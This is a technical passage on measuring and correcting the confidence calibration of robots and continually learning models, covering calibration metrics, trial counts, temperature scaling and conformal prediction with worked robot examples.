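The mobile robot described earlier predicted that it would stop after 2.0 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, but the true standard deviation was 0.3 m. Its 90% interval runs from 1.84 to 2.16 m and would contain only about 42% of its stops.

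Coverage means little without the interval's width. A predicted interval of 0 to 10 m would contain every stopping distance, but a controller that relied on it would never let the robot move.

Coverage also treats both ends of the interval alike, even if there is a wall at only one of them. A 90% interval normally leaves 5% of outcomes beyond each end. If no stops fall short of the interval and 10% overshoot it, coverage is exactly right, but the robot overshoots twice as often as predicted. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, describe a check that catches this. For several probabilities p, they find the value that the model expects the outcome to stay below with probability p. They then count the share p̂ of outcomes that did stay below it, and add up the squared differences:

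calibration error = Σ w (p − p̂)²,

where w is a weight for each level. In the overshooting example, p = 0.95 gives p̂ = 0.90.

Kuleshov and colleagues note that a model can pass this test while ignoring its inputs. For example, a braking model could predict the same distribution for every stop, based on the robot's whole record. Its intervals would be too wide on dry floors and too narrow on wet ones.

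Neither check measures how far the misses are from the interval, so an overshoot of 1 cm counts as much as one of 1 m. NLL does take the distance into account. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, each outcome y adds

log σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²) + constant.

If the actual standard deviation of the errors is 0.3 m, the average NLL without the constant is 2.2 for a predicted standard deviation of 0.1 m, −0.7 for 0.3 m, and 0.05 for 1 m. Lower is better, so NLL penalises intervals that are too wide as well as those that are too narrow.

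### Why good detectors can be badly calibrated

Researchers usually judge a failure detector by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success. It depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score or dividing it by a thousand doesn't change the AUROC.

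Suppose a robot attempts 100 jobs. It reports 99% confidence for the 80 that succeed and 98% for the 20 that fail. Every failure has lower confidence than every success, so the AUROC is a perfect 1.0, but the ECE is about 0.2. If the robot reported 80% every time, the ECE would be zero and the AUROC 0.5, no better than guessing.

Out-of-distribution detection is even further from calibration, because its AUROC measures how well a score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, whether or not the robot succeeds on them. In the household tests of *RoboCasa-Shift*, harsh lighting barely affected the robot, while strong blur stopped it completely. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would flag both. For VLA models, *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes detectors of failures or unfamiliar inputs from calibrated estimates of success.

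The word "calibration" can be misleading in this area. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses "task-level calibration" for the correlation between a policy's average uncertainty on a task and its success rate there. A high correlation shows that the policy is more uncertain on tasks it does worse at, but it doesn't make the uncertainty score a probability. *CalVLA* (2026), despite its name, explicitly says that it measures "failure discrimination", which is how well confidence ranks failures below successes.

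### Errors that cancel across tasks

Averaging over all packages hid the package arm's overconfidence on pouches, and errors on separate tasks can cancel out completely. Suppose a robot reports 90% confidence on two tasks and attempts each equally often. It succeeds 99% of the time on task A and 81% on task B. The pooled success rate is 90%, so the pooled calibration error is zero, even though the robot's confidence is off by 9 percentage points on each task.

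Calibration is likely to differ between tasks in a continual learner. *MT-CC* (Yun, Choi and Han, 2026) found that the gap between confidence and accuracy grows at different rates for different tasks and is generally larger for old tasks than for new ones.

Pooling results over time can hide errors in the same way. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) warns that a weather forecast's biases in different seasons can cancel out when the seasons are checked together. Prediction sets have the same problem. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that the right coverage overall does not guarantee the right coverage for each class.

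Testing each task separately solves this problem but takes more trials. A tester needs about 100 attempts at task B alone to have an 80% chance of detecting the 9-point error on that task with an ordinary significance test.

### Errors that small samples create

Suppose a perfectly calibrated robot attempts 100 jobs with confidences all close to 80%, and the tester sorts them into ten bins of ten. On average, eight jobs in each bin succeed, but chance may produce seven successes in one bin and nine in another. Both count as 10-point errors in ECE. The expected ECE is about 0.10, although the true error is zero. The expected ECE would be about 0.03 with 100 jobs per bin and about 0.01 with 1,000.

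*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) calculates this bias exactly for squared errors. For a calibrated model whose confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the measured squared error averages about K/(6n) with K bins and n trials. With ten bins and 100 trials, that is 0.017, or 0.13 after taking the square root. Using fewer bins reduces the bias but lets more errors cancel inside each bin.

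More data cannot solve the problem completely without some assumption about the model. If every confidence value occurs only once, the tester sees one outcome for each and cannot distinguish a robot that succeeds at random 80% of the time from one that always succeeds at some exact confidence values and always fails at others in between. For most networks, it is reasonable to assume that the success rate changes fairly smoothly with confidence.

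Under that assumption, Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE avoids bins. It sorts the trials by confidence and multiplies the errors of neighbours:

rankECE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − cᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ₊₁).

If the robot is calibrated, neighbouring errors are independent and average zero, so their products also average zero. If it is overconfident by 10 points throughout, the products average about 0.01, the square of the gap. Using these products removes the upward bias but not the noise. For 100 trials near 80% confidence, the test based on rankECE would have only an even chance of detecting a constant gap of about 16 points. Comparing average confidence with the success rate would have the same chance of detecting a gap of about 7 points, but it would miss overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel out.

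V-ECE, an estimator from Berta and colleagues, fits a correction to part of the data and uses only the correction's direction, up or down, on the rest. For each remaining trial, it adds confidence minus outcome if the correction would lower the confidence, and outcome minus confidence if it would raise it. A wrong direction can only reduce the expected total, so on average the result does not exceed the true error. On two-class problems where the true error was known, most estimators that reused their fitting data overestimated it in 69–98% of cases, while versions of V-ECE did so in 13–34%.

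An estimate of calibration error that tends to be low is good for proving that a robot is miscalibrated, but less suitable for approving one, because a small value could mean either good calibration or a poor correction. Approval needs an upper limit on the error. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) offers an interval for the squared error that was valid with as few as 100 samples in its simulations. Intervals from the bootstrap, a common method that resamples the same data, missed the true value too often when the error was small.

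A tester can check whether a robot's ECE is evidence of miscalibration without any of these methods. A computer simulates a success or failure for each trial, with the probability of success equal to the reported confidence, and then calculates the ECE across all the simulated trials. Repeating this 1,000 times shows the range of ECEs a calibrated robot would usually get from the same number of trials. If the real ECE is within that range, the test has found no evidence of miscalibration.

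### How many trials a rare failure takes

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than 1% of the time. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of n trials without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. The test therefore requires 299 trials without a failure, or 473 trials if one failure is allowed.

A robot whose true failure rate is below the 1% limit may still not pass the test, which requires 299 trials without a failure. A robot with a true failure rate of 0.5% passes only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% passes 74% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% increases the number of trials needed to about 3,000.

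Tests of physical robot arms typically use only 10 to 60 trials, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026). If a robot succeeds in all 10 trials, the 95% interval for its true success rate still extends down to 72%, according to a table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026). With 20 successes in 20 trials, the lower limit is 83.2%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 attempts per task for conclusions about single tasks. Even with 100 attempts, a success rate near 90% is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way.

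There may be fewer independent trials than recorded ones. *Physical AI* notes that trials can share an operator or a setup. If 100 trials come from ten sessions of ten, and outcomes within a session have a correlation of 0.3, the 100 trials carry about as much information as 27 independent trials.

Researchers can run fewer trials when they only want to know which of two policies is better. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a sequential test that scores partial progress and needs 18 trials to establish a difference that would take 80 with pass-or-fail results. Scoring partial progress is less helpful for calibration because, if confidence refers to finishing the job, the tester needs to know whether the robot finished it.

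### Which event the confidence refers to

A robot arm that handles packages may estimate a 97% chance that a package is a pouch, a 90% chance that its next movement will bring the gripper into position, and an 80% chance that the pouch will reach the shelf. The tester has to compare each estimate with its own outcome, because a correctly labeled pouch can still slip.

The probability that a VLA model gives to its next action is especially easy to misread. Many of these models assign a probability to each movement in a list and choose one. If two ways around an obstacle are equally good, the model may give each 50%, even though either would almost certainly succeed. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give the example of an empty gripper that opens and closes while the arm moves. A policy that learned from people who did this at random will be uncertain about the gripper, but that uncertainty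 doesn't matter to the task.

High probabilities for individual actions don't guarantee that the whole job will succeed. If a job has 50 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of going right, and any error ruins it, the job succeeds only 61% of the time. But multiplying the steps' probabilities gives a poor estimate for real jobs, because errors are seldom independent and robots can recover from some of them.

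Each use needs its own kind of confidence. Label confidence suits the choice of images for people to label, and a controller that keeps a margin from a wall needs the uncertainty of the next movement. Deciding whether to hand over a job requires the probability that the whole job will succeed. Huang and colleagues define it as

P(the task succeeds | the instruction and everything observed so far).

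"Succeeds" also needs a definition that testers can apply consistently. If an arm shelves a pouch upside down, or drops it three times first, one tester may record a success and another a failure.

### When to read it

Task confidence can change from step to step, while the outcome arrives only at the end. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, mainly use the confidence before the first movement, when stopping is safest. They also measured it throughout simulated tasks and found calibration best around the midpoint. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues calculate a separate Brier score for each time t:

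Brier score at t = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ,ₜ − yᵢ)²,

where cᵢ,ₜ is the confidence in attempt i at time t and yᵢ is the final result.

Attempts of different lengths are awkward to compare. Zollo and Zemel align them by the percentage of each attempt completed, which they can calculate only afterwards because the robot doesn't know in advance when an attempt will end. The same percentage can also fall at different stages of the task. Halfway through, the arm may be lifting the pouch in a successful attempt but still searching for a grip in a failed one.

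Averaging confidence over a whole attempt, or taking its lowest value, can also make calibration look better than it is. Both methods include readings from after the pouch has burst, when a warning is correct but too late. The best reading for deciding whether to ask for help is probably the last one before stopping would cause problems, which for the arm is when the gripper hovers over the pouch.

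Reporting confidence more often does not give the tester more trials. If a robot reports its confidence 200 times in each of 100 attempts, the tester has 20,000 confidence values but only 100 outcomes. Treating the values as independent would make the results look far more certain than they are.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

A robot that keeps learning needs its calibration measured on every earlier task after each update, so the results form a matrix of tasks and updates. Suppose the package arm learned to handle pouches in April and cardboard tubes in June. The table gives the arm's confidence minus its accuracy, in percentage points, so a positive number means overconfidence.

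| After training in | Boxes, mailers and bags | Pouches | Tubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | +2 | not yet learned | not yet learned |
| April | +9 | +3 | not yet learned |
| June | +14 | +8 | −4 |

If 70% of the packages in June are tubes, 20% are the original kinds and 10% are pouches, the pooled gap is only 0.8 points, but the matrix shows that the robot is 14 points overconfident on the original kinds and getting worse. To evaluate a method for correcting confidence, *DATS* (Serra and Buettner, 2025) supplements the average ECE with the change on the newest task and the largest worsening on any task. The two added figures would be just as informative after an update.

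Computing the matrix requires test data from every old task. Li and colleagues assume that a separate test set for each task stays available throughout, and they don't use these sets for training or correction. A prior-based learner can keep learning after deleting its old photographs, but someone else must then keep a set for testing.

Stored photographs are enough for testing labels, and a computer can go through thousands of them after each update. Movements are harder to test because an updated policy moves differently, and a recording of the old policy cannot show whether the new movement would have worked. If each of 20 updates adds a task, testing every task learned so far after each update takes 210 tests. At 100 physical trials per test, a robot that ran 50 trials a day would need 420 days to complete them.

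Unfamiliar conditions, such as new lighting, a moved camera or an unknown kind of package, also need their own tests. Mixing a few of these cases into a large familiar test set would hide them. Unlabelled images can show that conditions have changed, but according to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, they cannot show whether prediction sets still have the right coverage for each class if any kind of change is possible. Checking that coverage requires labelled examples from the new conditions.

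Each update also restarts the count of trials. The household robot does 50 jobs a day and learns every night, so even a day without a failure rules out only failure rates above about 5.8% for that day's version. The previous day's trials remain relevant if the update was small, but a tester would have to justify combining them with the new ones.

Checking calibration repeatedly causes false alarms. A daily test with the usual 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 a year for a perfectly calibrated robot. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) criticizes ordinary monitoring for this and proposes a method that limits false alarms however long it runs.

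Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, apply e-values to weather forecasts for the same purpose. An e-value works like the winnings from a series of bets against the robot. Suppose the robot reports 90% confidence on every job, and the tester suspects that the true rate is 80%. The e-value starts at 1, and the tester multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 after each success and by 0.2/0.1 after each failure. If the robot is calibrated, the e-value stays the same on average, since 0.9 × 0.889 + 0.1 × 2 = 1. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so the tester can check it after every job. If the robot succeeds 80% of the time, the e-value reaches 20 after about 70 jobs on average.

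This kind of test can continue through updates, because each bet is fair as long as the version in use at the time is calibrated. A score of 20 is evidence that at least one version was not calibrated. A low score does not show that the newest version is calibrated, because that version may have done only a few jobs.

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) describes another option, a control chart that accumulates evidence of miscalibration, including when new subtypes of an object appear. The chart reacts more slowly to new subtypes that appear only occasionally, so a rare kind of package could cause many errors before the chart signals.

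### A test protocol for a learning robot

For a robot such as the package arm, a workable test after each update could go as follows.

1. Before testing, write down which event the confidence refers to, what counts as success, when to read the confidence, and how large a gap is acceptable.
2. Freeze a copy of the updated model. Let it act even when its confidence is low, in a place where failures do no harm. If it asked for help instead, nobody would learn whether it would have succeeded.
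3. Test every earlier task, the newest task and each altered condition separately, with cases that played no part in training or in correcting the confidence. Plan for about 100 independent trials to find a gap of 9 points at 90% confidence, and about 300 without a failure to show a failure rate below 1%.
4. For each task and condition, report the number of trials, the success rate with its interval, the average confidence and the direction of the gap. Add the Brier score, and give an ECE only with its number of bins and the value that a calibrated robot would get from as many trials. For distances and forces, report the misses on each side and the width of the intervals.
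5. Judge the update by its worst result on any task or condition, not by the average. If there are too few trials to decide, keep the old version or have the robot ask for help on that task.
6. After release, record the confidence and outcome of every job and run a sequential test on them. Start a new count of trials for each version.

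## Correcting confidence after training

If a test shows that the package arm is 14 points overconfident on its original packages, engineers can change how the network learns, or they can leave the network unchanged and correct its outputs using labelled examples it did not train on. The second approach does not need the learner's posterior to be right, and it also works on networks without one.

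### Rescaling a classifier's confidence

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit z by the same number T before that last step:

p(class k) = exp(z_k/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T).

Suppose the arm must choose between "pouch", with a logit of 4, and "bag", with a logit of 1. With T = 1, its confidence in "pouch" is 54.6/(54.6 + 2.7), or 95%. With T = 2, the logits become 2 and 0.5, and the confidence falls to 82%. If the arm is right on 82% of the packages with these logits, T = 2 is the right temperature. The prediction is still "pouch", because dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which is largest.

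Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on the held-out examples. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) tested this on image and text classifiers, most of which had calibration errors of 4 to 10%. They suggest that overconfidence arises because once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident.

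Other corrections are more flexible. Platt scaling, an older method for two outcomes such as "the grip holds" and "the grip fails", multiplies the network's score by one number, adds another, and converts the result to a probability. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset. Matrix scaling lets every corrected logit depend on all the original ones. The table shows how the corrections performed on a 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 classes, with 5,000 held-out images for fitting the correction.

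| Correction | Numbers to fit | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1.3% |
| Vector scaling | 200 | 1.3% |
| Matrix scaling | 10,100 | 25.5% |

Matrix scaling had too many parameters to fit and made calibration worse. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) notes that matrix scaling can compete with temperature scaling when carefully constrained. The paper also proves that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes the predicted class, so other linear corrections, including matrix scaling, can reduce accuracy.

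Even temperature scaling can fail on a small held-out set. If the set contains no errors, the likelihood keeps improving as T approaches zero, which pushes the confidence towards 100%. An arm that is right 98% of the time has a 13% chance of making no errors on 100 packages. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at 1 or above so that the correction never raises the confidence.

A temperature also goes out of date when a robot keeps learning. Suppose an update doubles the arm's logits to 8 and 2 without making it more accurate. If T stays at 2, the arm's confidence returns to 95%. Refitting T takes a fraction of a second but requires labelled examples from the packages the arm now handles, because Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data and the later data come from the same distribution.

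A single temperature also cannot correct both overconfidence and underconfidence. In June, the arm was 14 points overconfident on its original packages and 4 points underconfident on tubes. Any T above 1 helps with the original packages but makes the error on tubes worse. Separate temperatures would solve this, but the arm would have to identify the kind of package before choosing one. For continual learners, Replayed Calibration fits the correction on stored examples from earlier tasks, and for robot policies, action-wise Platt scaling corrects confidence separately for each part of a robot's movement.

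### Correcting predicted distances

Kuleshov and colleagues extended rescaling to continuous quantities such as stopping distances. If the model predicts that 95% of outcomes will fall below some value, but only 80 of 100 do, their method relabels that value as the 80% level.

The mobile robot predicts that it will stop after 2.0 m, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, but the true standard deviation is 0.3 m. Its predicted 95% level is 2.16 m, yet only about 71% of its stops are shorter than that. In the corrected model, 2.16 m is the 71% level and the 95% level is about 2.49 m. Under the original model, the robot would exceed 2.49 m less than once in a million stops.

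Kuleshov and colleagues fit the whole curve with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting function that never decreases. This reduced the calibration error of an approximate Bayesian neural network on all eight small data sets they tested, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017, and that of Bayesian linear regression on six of them. The method needs enough independent data from unchanged conditions.

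In *f-Cal*, Bhatt, Mani and colleagues (2021) found that isotonic regression did not scale to their large robot-vision tasks, so they build calibration into training instead. For each batch of images, f-Cal divides every error by its predicted standard deviation and penalises the network if the results do not follow the expected distribution. This needs no held-out examples, but they assume familiar inputs and low epistemic uncertainty, and these assumptions fit poorly when a robot has just encountered a new product.

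### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers, sized to contain the right one at a chosen rate, 1 − α. Here α is the share of misses the user will accept, for example 10%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version, split conformal prediction.

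1. Take n labelled examples that the model did not train on, and give each a score s that is high when the model was badly wrong. For a classifier, s can be 1 minus the probability it gave to the true label.
2. Sort the scores and find the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest and rounding up. Call it q.
3. For a new input, include every label whose score would be at most q.

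With 99 packages and α = 0.1, the position is 90. If the 90th score is 0.88, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 12%. A package with 80% for pouch, 15% for bag and 5% for mailer gets the set {pouch, bag}, while a package with 97% for bag gets {bag}.

The proof depends only on ranks. If the new package comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and in that case the set contains the true label. In general,

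1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

where the upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal.

This argument holds even if the model is inaccurate and its probabilities are uncalibrated. For the braking robot, the score can be the absolute error divided by the predicted standard deviation. Because the true spread is three times the predicted one, q is about 4.9 instead of 1.6. The interval becomes 2.0 ± 0.49 m, so conformal prediction corrects the threefold error without anyone needing to know its cause.

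The 90% is an average over all new cases and all the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. With 99 examples, the coverage from any one calibration set typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. Coverage can also be poor for one group even when the average meets the target. If one package in ten is a pouch, the network that gave 92.5% confidence to everything meets a 90% target with one-label sets, although those sets contain the right answer for only about half of the pouches.

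### How a learning robot breaks the guarantee

The rank argument needs the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. A learning robot breaks this condition because both the world and the model change. New cases come from a different distribution, and the stored scores came from an earlier version of the network.

A correct interval can become wrong when conditions change. Suppose a robot with new brakes has a correct 90% interval for stopping distance of 1.84 to 2.16 m. If worn brakes increase the average to 2.2 m, the interval contains only 36% of stops. *Conformal Uncertainty Indicator for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) calls this shortfall from 90% the coverage gap.

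The most direct evidence on what happens when the model itself changes comes from language models. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) trained five of them on sequences of tasks, keeping the conformal thresholds set before that training. Over seven sequences of classification tasks, coverage fell by an average of 20.6 points and accuracy by 5.4 points. In the most extreme case, coverage dropped from 92% to 61% while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value.

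Coverage is more fragile than accuracy because it depends on whether the right answer's probability crosses a fixed threshold, while accuracy depends only on which label has the highest probability. An update can lower the right answer's probability from 60% to 45% without changing the prediction. In one of the experiments, shifts in the distribution of scores accounted for 89% of the variation in coverage changes, while shifts in accuracy accounted for only 18%.

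Some of the comparisons are less striking than they look. After training on an unrelated task, a smaller model's coverage on one task fell from 87% to 34%, while its accuracy changed by two points. But the task had three possible answers and the model had started at 30% accuracy, so it had little to lose. Coverage sometimes rose, in a few cases to 100%, so an old threshold can also make prediction sets needlessly large.

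Ten continual-learning methods reduced forgetting, but coverage still fell by 22 to 30 points. Replay with a 5% store of old examples lost 1.7 points of accuracy and 22.8 points of coverage. In results for one model on a mixed sequence of tasks, recalculating the thresholds after each update worked much better.

| What the researchers recalculated after the updates | Coverage lost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.1 points |
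| One threshold, from the latest task only | 12.8 points |
| A temperature for each task | 11.4 points |
| One threshold, from all tasks together | 5.6 points |
| A threshold for each task, from 200 examples | 1.8 points |

A single threshold for all tasks guarantees coverage only on average across them. Separate thresholds guarantee coverage for each task, but, like separate temperatures, they can be used only when the current task is known.

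The package arm could use the same remedy. It would keep 200 labelled photographs of each kind of package out of training, run them through the network after every update, and recompute the quantiles, without needing any new labels. This deals with changes in the model but not in the world, because photographs taken in January still show the lamps and packaging in use then.

### Adjusting the interval after each error

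To follow a changing world, a robot needs feedback from its current work. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the conformal recipe but let the miss rate used to build the set vary over time. After each outcome, the rule is

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where α is the target miss rate, α_t is the rate used at step t, and err_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the set and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how strongly each outcome counts. A miss lowers α_t, which widens the next interval, and a success narrows it slightly.

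Suppose the braking robot has a target miss rate of 10%, a step size of 0.05 and a store of scores recorded when its brakes were new. The brakes wear after the first stop. Each miss then lowers α_t by 0.045, and each success raises it by 0.005.

| Stop | α_t | Predicted interval | Actual distance | Result | Next α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 1.84–2.16 m | 2.05 m | inside | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 1.84–2.16 m | 2.21 m | miss | 0.060 |
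| 3 | 0.060 | 1.81–2.19 m | 2.24 m | miss | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 1.76–2.24 m | 2.19 m | inside | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 1.77–2.23 m | 2.22 m | inside | 0.025 |

The interval has adapted after two misses, but it has also widened on the short side, where the robot had no problem. A third miss in a row would have pushed α_t below zero, where the rule gives an infinitely wide interval. A controller that keeps a margin from a wall would then not let the robot move at all, so the robot would get no new stops to learn from.

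Gibbs and Candès used a much smaller step size, 0.005, because large steps make the intervals swing between too wide and too narrow. They prove that for any sequence of data, after T steps,

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

The bound holds because α_t can never go far below 0, where the interval is infinite and cannot miss, or far above 1, where the set is empty and always misses. Every miss lowers α_t and every success raises it, so keeping α_t in this range keeps the average miss rate close to the target over many stops. With a target and starting value of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005, the bound is 181/T. Guaranteeing an average miss rate within one percentage point of the target therefore takes 18,100 stops, or about a year at 50 stops a day.

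Most of that slack covers runs with fewer misses than expected. By the same reasoning, the robot can never exceed the expected number of misses by more than 21, but those extra misses can come all at once. If the brakes suddenly fail badly, the robot could miss 23 times in a row, in less than half a day, before the interval becomes infinite, and the long-run average would still be correct. The theorem limits average error over time, so a person standing in front of the robot cannot use it to judge the next stop.

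Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility. They show results for four stocks, which they picked from 12 because a fixed miss rate clearly failed on them. The adaptive method kept its two-year average coverage close to 90% on all four. Their separate result about accuracy over short periods assumes that nobody refits the model. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes that assumption and presents a method that adapts to the size of the shift.

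### A planner that asks when several options remain

A robot can use a conformal set to determine when to ask for help. It acts if the set contains one option and asks if it contains more. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) builds this rule into KnowNo, a system for robots that use a language model to plan. For example, if someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, the language model lists up to four possible actions, and the system adds the option "not listed here". The model then assigns each option a probability, and conformal prediction is used to select which options stay in the set.

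The researchers calibrated KnowNo on 400 scenarios. Labelling them took 1.5 hours for single decisions and about four hours for tasks with several steps. In tasks with several steps, each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not exchangeable. KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one example and scores it by the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct step.

In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food by a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the planner knew. The target success rate was 75%. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options until their combined probability reaches a threshold. Ren and colleagues tuned this threshold so that both methods planned equally well in simulation.

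| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with a request for help | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 38% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo came very close to its target, but with 50 trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 84%. It also needed a person in almost every trial, partly because the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

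A second test, with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, shows that the guarantee does not cover whether the robot completes its task. The robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, above the 85% target, but completed only 76% of the tasks. Ren and colleagues assume that the robot sees every object correctly and can carry out any action it chooses, that the person always gives the right answer, and that new scenarios resemble the 400 in the calibration set. The language model did not change during the tests, so they do not show whether KnowNo's guarantee would hold after an update.

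### Learning from an expert who changes methods

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) tested conformal prediction on robots that learn during use. In interactive imitation learning, a robot copies an expert's demonstrations, tries the task, receives corrections, and trains again on the corrections too. The expert does not correct every movement, so the robot often cannot check whether its prediction interval contained the right movement.

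Their method adjusts the width of the interval, q, directly, which avoids infinite intervals:

q_(t+1) = q_t + (γ_t/p_t)(err_t − α), when the expert gives a correct movement,

and q stays the same otherwise. The number p_t is the probability of getting feedback at that moment. If the expert responds a fifth of the time, each response counts five times as much, to make up for those that are missing. The robot keeps separate widths for errors in each direction and asks for help when the interval becomes too wide.

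In simulation, a robot learned to carry a cup to a goal, and the expert later switched to a different goal. With conformal intervals, the expert's share of movements rose immediately from about 20% to about 60%. With an older method, which measures disagreement among three networks, it rose only to about 30%. When the goal changed, up to 40% of the expert's movements fell outside the conformal intervals, compared with 100% for the older method, whose intervals extended three standard deviations each way and should have contained nearly everything. The rates later settled at about 20% and 40%, respectively.

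The advantage depended on the kind of change. The two methods performed about equally well when the expert kept the same goal and the robot started from a new position. A warehouse robot may encounter new surroundings more often than a supervisor with new preferences.

Zhao and colleagues then tested both methods on a real seven-joint arm that had learned from 50 demonstrations to wipe a line off a whiteboard with a straight stroke. When the expert switched to a zigzag, the arm asked for considerably more help with the conformal method than with the disagreement method. After retraining on the corrections from 25 runs, it also made a clearer zigzag with the conformal method, although the researchers judged this by looking at its paths.

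Dividing by p_t works only if the probability of feedback is known. In the whiteboard trial, the software kept that probability constant by prompting the expert at random 20% of the time. A real supervisor is more likely to step in when the robot is about to make a mistake, so the feedback would include too many errors and too few successes. Zhao and colleagues also point out that their guarantee holds in the long run, whereas real deployments are finite. The widths reset at the start of each run, and a simulated run lasted at most 100 steps, which leaves little time for an average to settle.

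### Set size as a sign of forgetting

*A Conformal Predictive Measure for Assessing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pitsiorlas, Jamoussi and Kountouris, 2025) uses the size of conformal sets to detect lost skills. After each update, the method recalculates the threshold on held-out examples from all earlier tasks and measures the average number of labels in the sets for those tasks. If the network has forgotten how to tell a mailer from a bag, it needs larger sets to reach the same coverage.

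Pitsiorlas and colleagues trained a small network on four image collections, starting with five classes and adding the other five later. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), the link between set size and accuracy on old tasks ranged from 0.18 to 0.80, and it was usually stronger when the network used elastic weight consolidation. They call the relationship strong, but it never exceeded 0.27 for plain networks on photographs of clothing.

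The method's practical benefit is also limited. Setting the threshold requires labelled examples of the old tasks, and anyone who has those can measure accuracy on them directly. Pitsiorlas and colleagues report that accepting more misses makes the sets larger, whereas in standard conformal prediction it makes them smaller. Their results may therefore not carry over to the standard method.

### Do wrappers make Bayesian training unnecessary?

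Robots arguably don't need Bayesian training, because conformal prediction can wrap any model. Bayesian training also takes extra computation, and its uncertainty estimates rest on assumptions that may be wrong. In *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (2024), a Bayesian neural network failed to reach its stated coverage, and a conformal wrapper corrected this. Kuleshov and colleagues observe that even the distance from a single prediction can be enough to produce calibrated intervals.

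A wrapper can only work with the score it receives. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that if the scores don't rank easy and hard cases correctly, the prediction sets keep their coverage but become useless. For example, when Ren and colleagues replaced KnowNo's language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured some answer letters over others, the system still met its 85% target in tests without a physical robot, but it asked for help 86% of the time instead of 67%. King's College London's *Generalization and Informativeness of Conformal Prediction* describes a mathematical bound which implies that a base model that generalises worse gives larger sets.

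A good Bayesian model can provide a better score, especially where data are scarce. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) used simulated data that matched the model's prior. The Bayesian intervals were well calibrated everywhere, while the conformal ones were much too wide in regions with few examples. But a robot's designers rarely know that their prior is right, and mean-field networks can be overconfident where examples are few. The argument therefore supports using a good measure of uncertainty, which could come from an ensemble as well as from a Bayesian model.

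The two approaches can work together. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection* (2026) uses a Bayesian model to decide which answers to include and a conformal constraint to decide how many. In a test with several separate likely answers, this reduced the average set size from 4.82 to 2.07 while meeting the coverage requirement. The coverage holds even if the Bayesian model is wrong.

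Labelled feedback is the harder requirement for a robot to meet. An image classifier can be recalibrated with stored photographs, but recalibrating a robot's grip threshold takes new grip attempts after each update. The household robot would need four days to make 200 attempts, which is too long if it learns every night. Until it gets feedback, the robot can rely only on its own uncertainty estimate.

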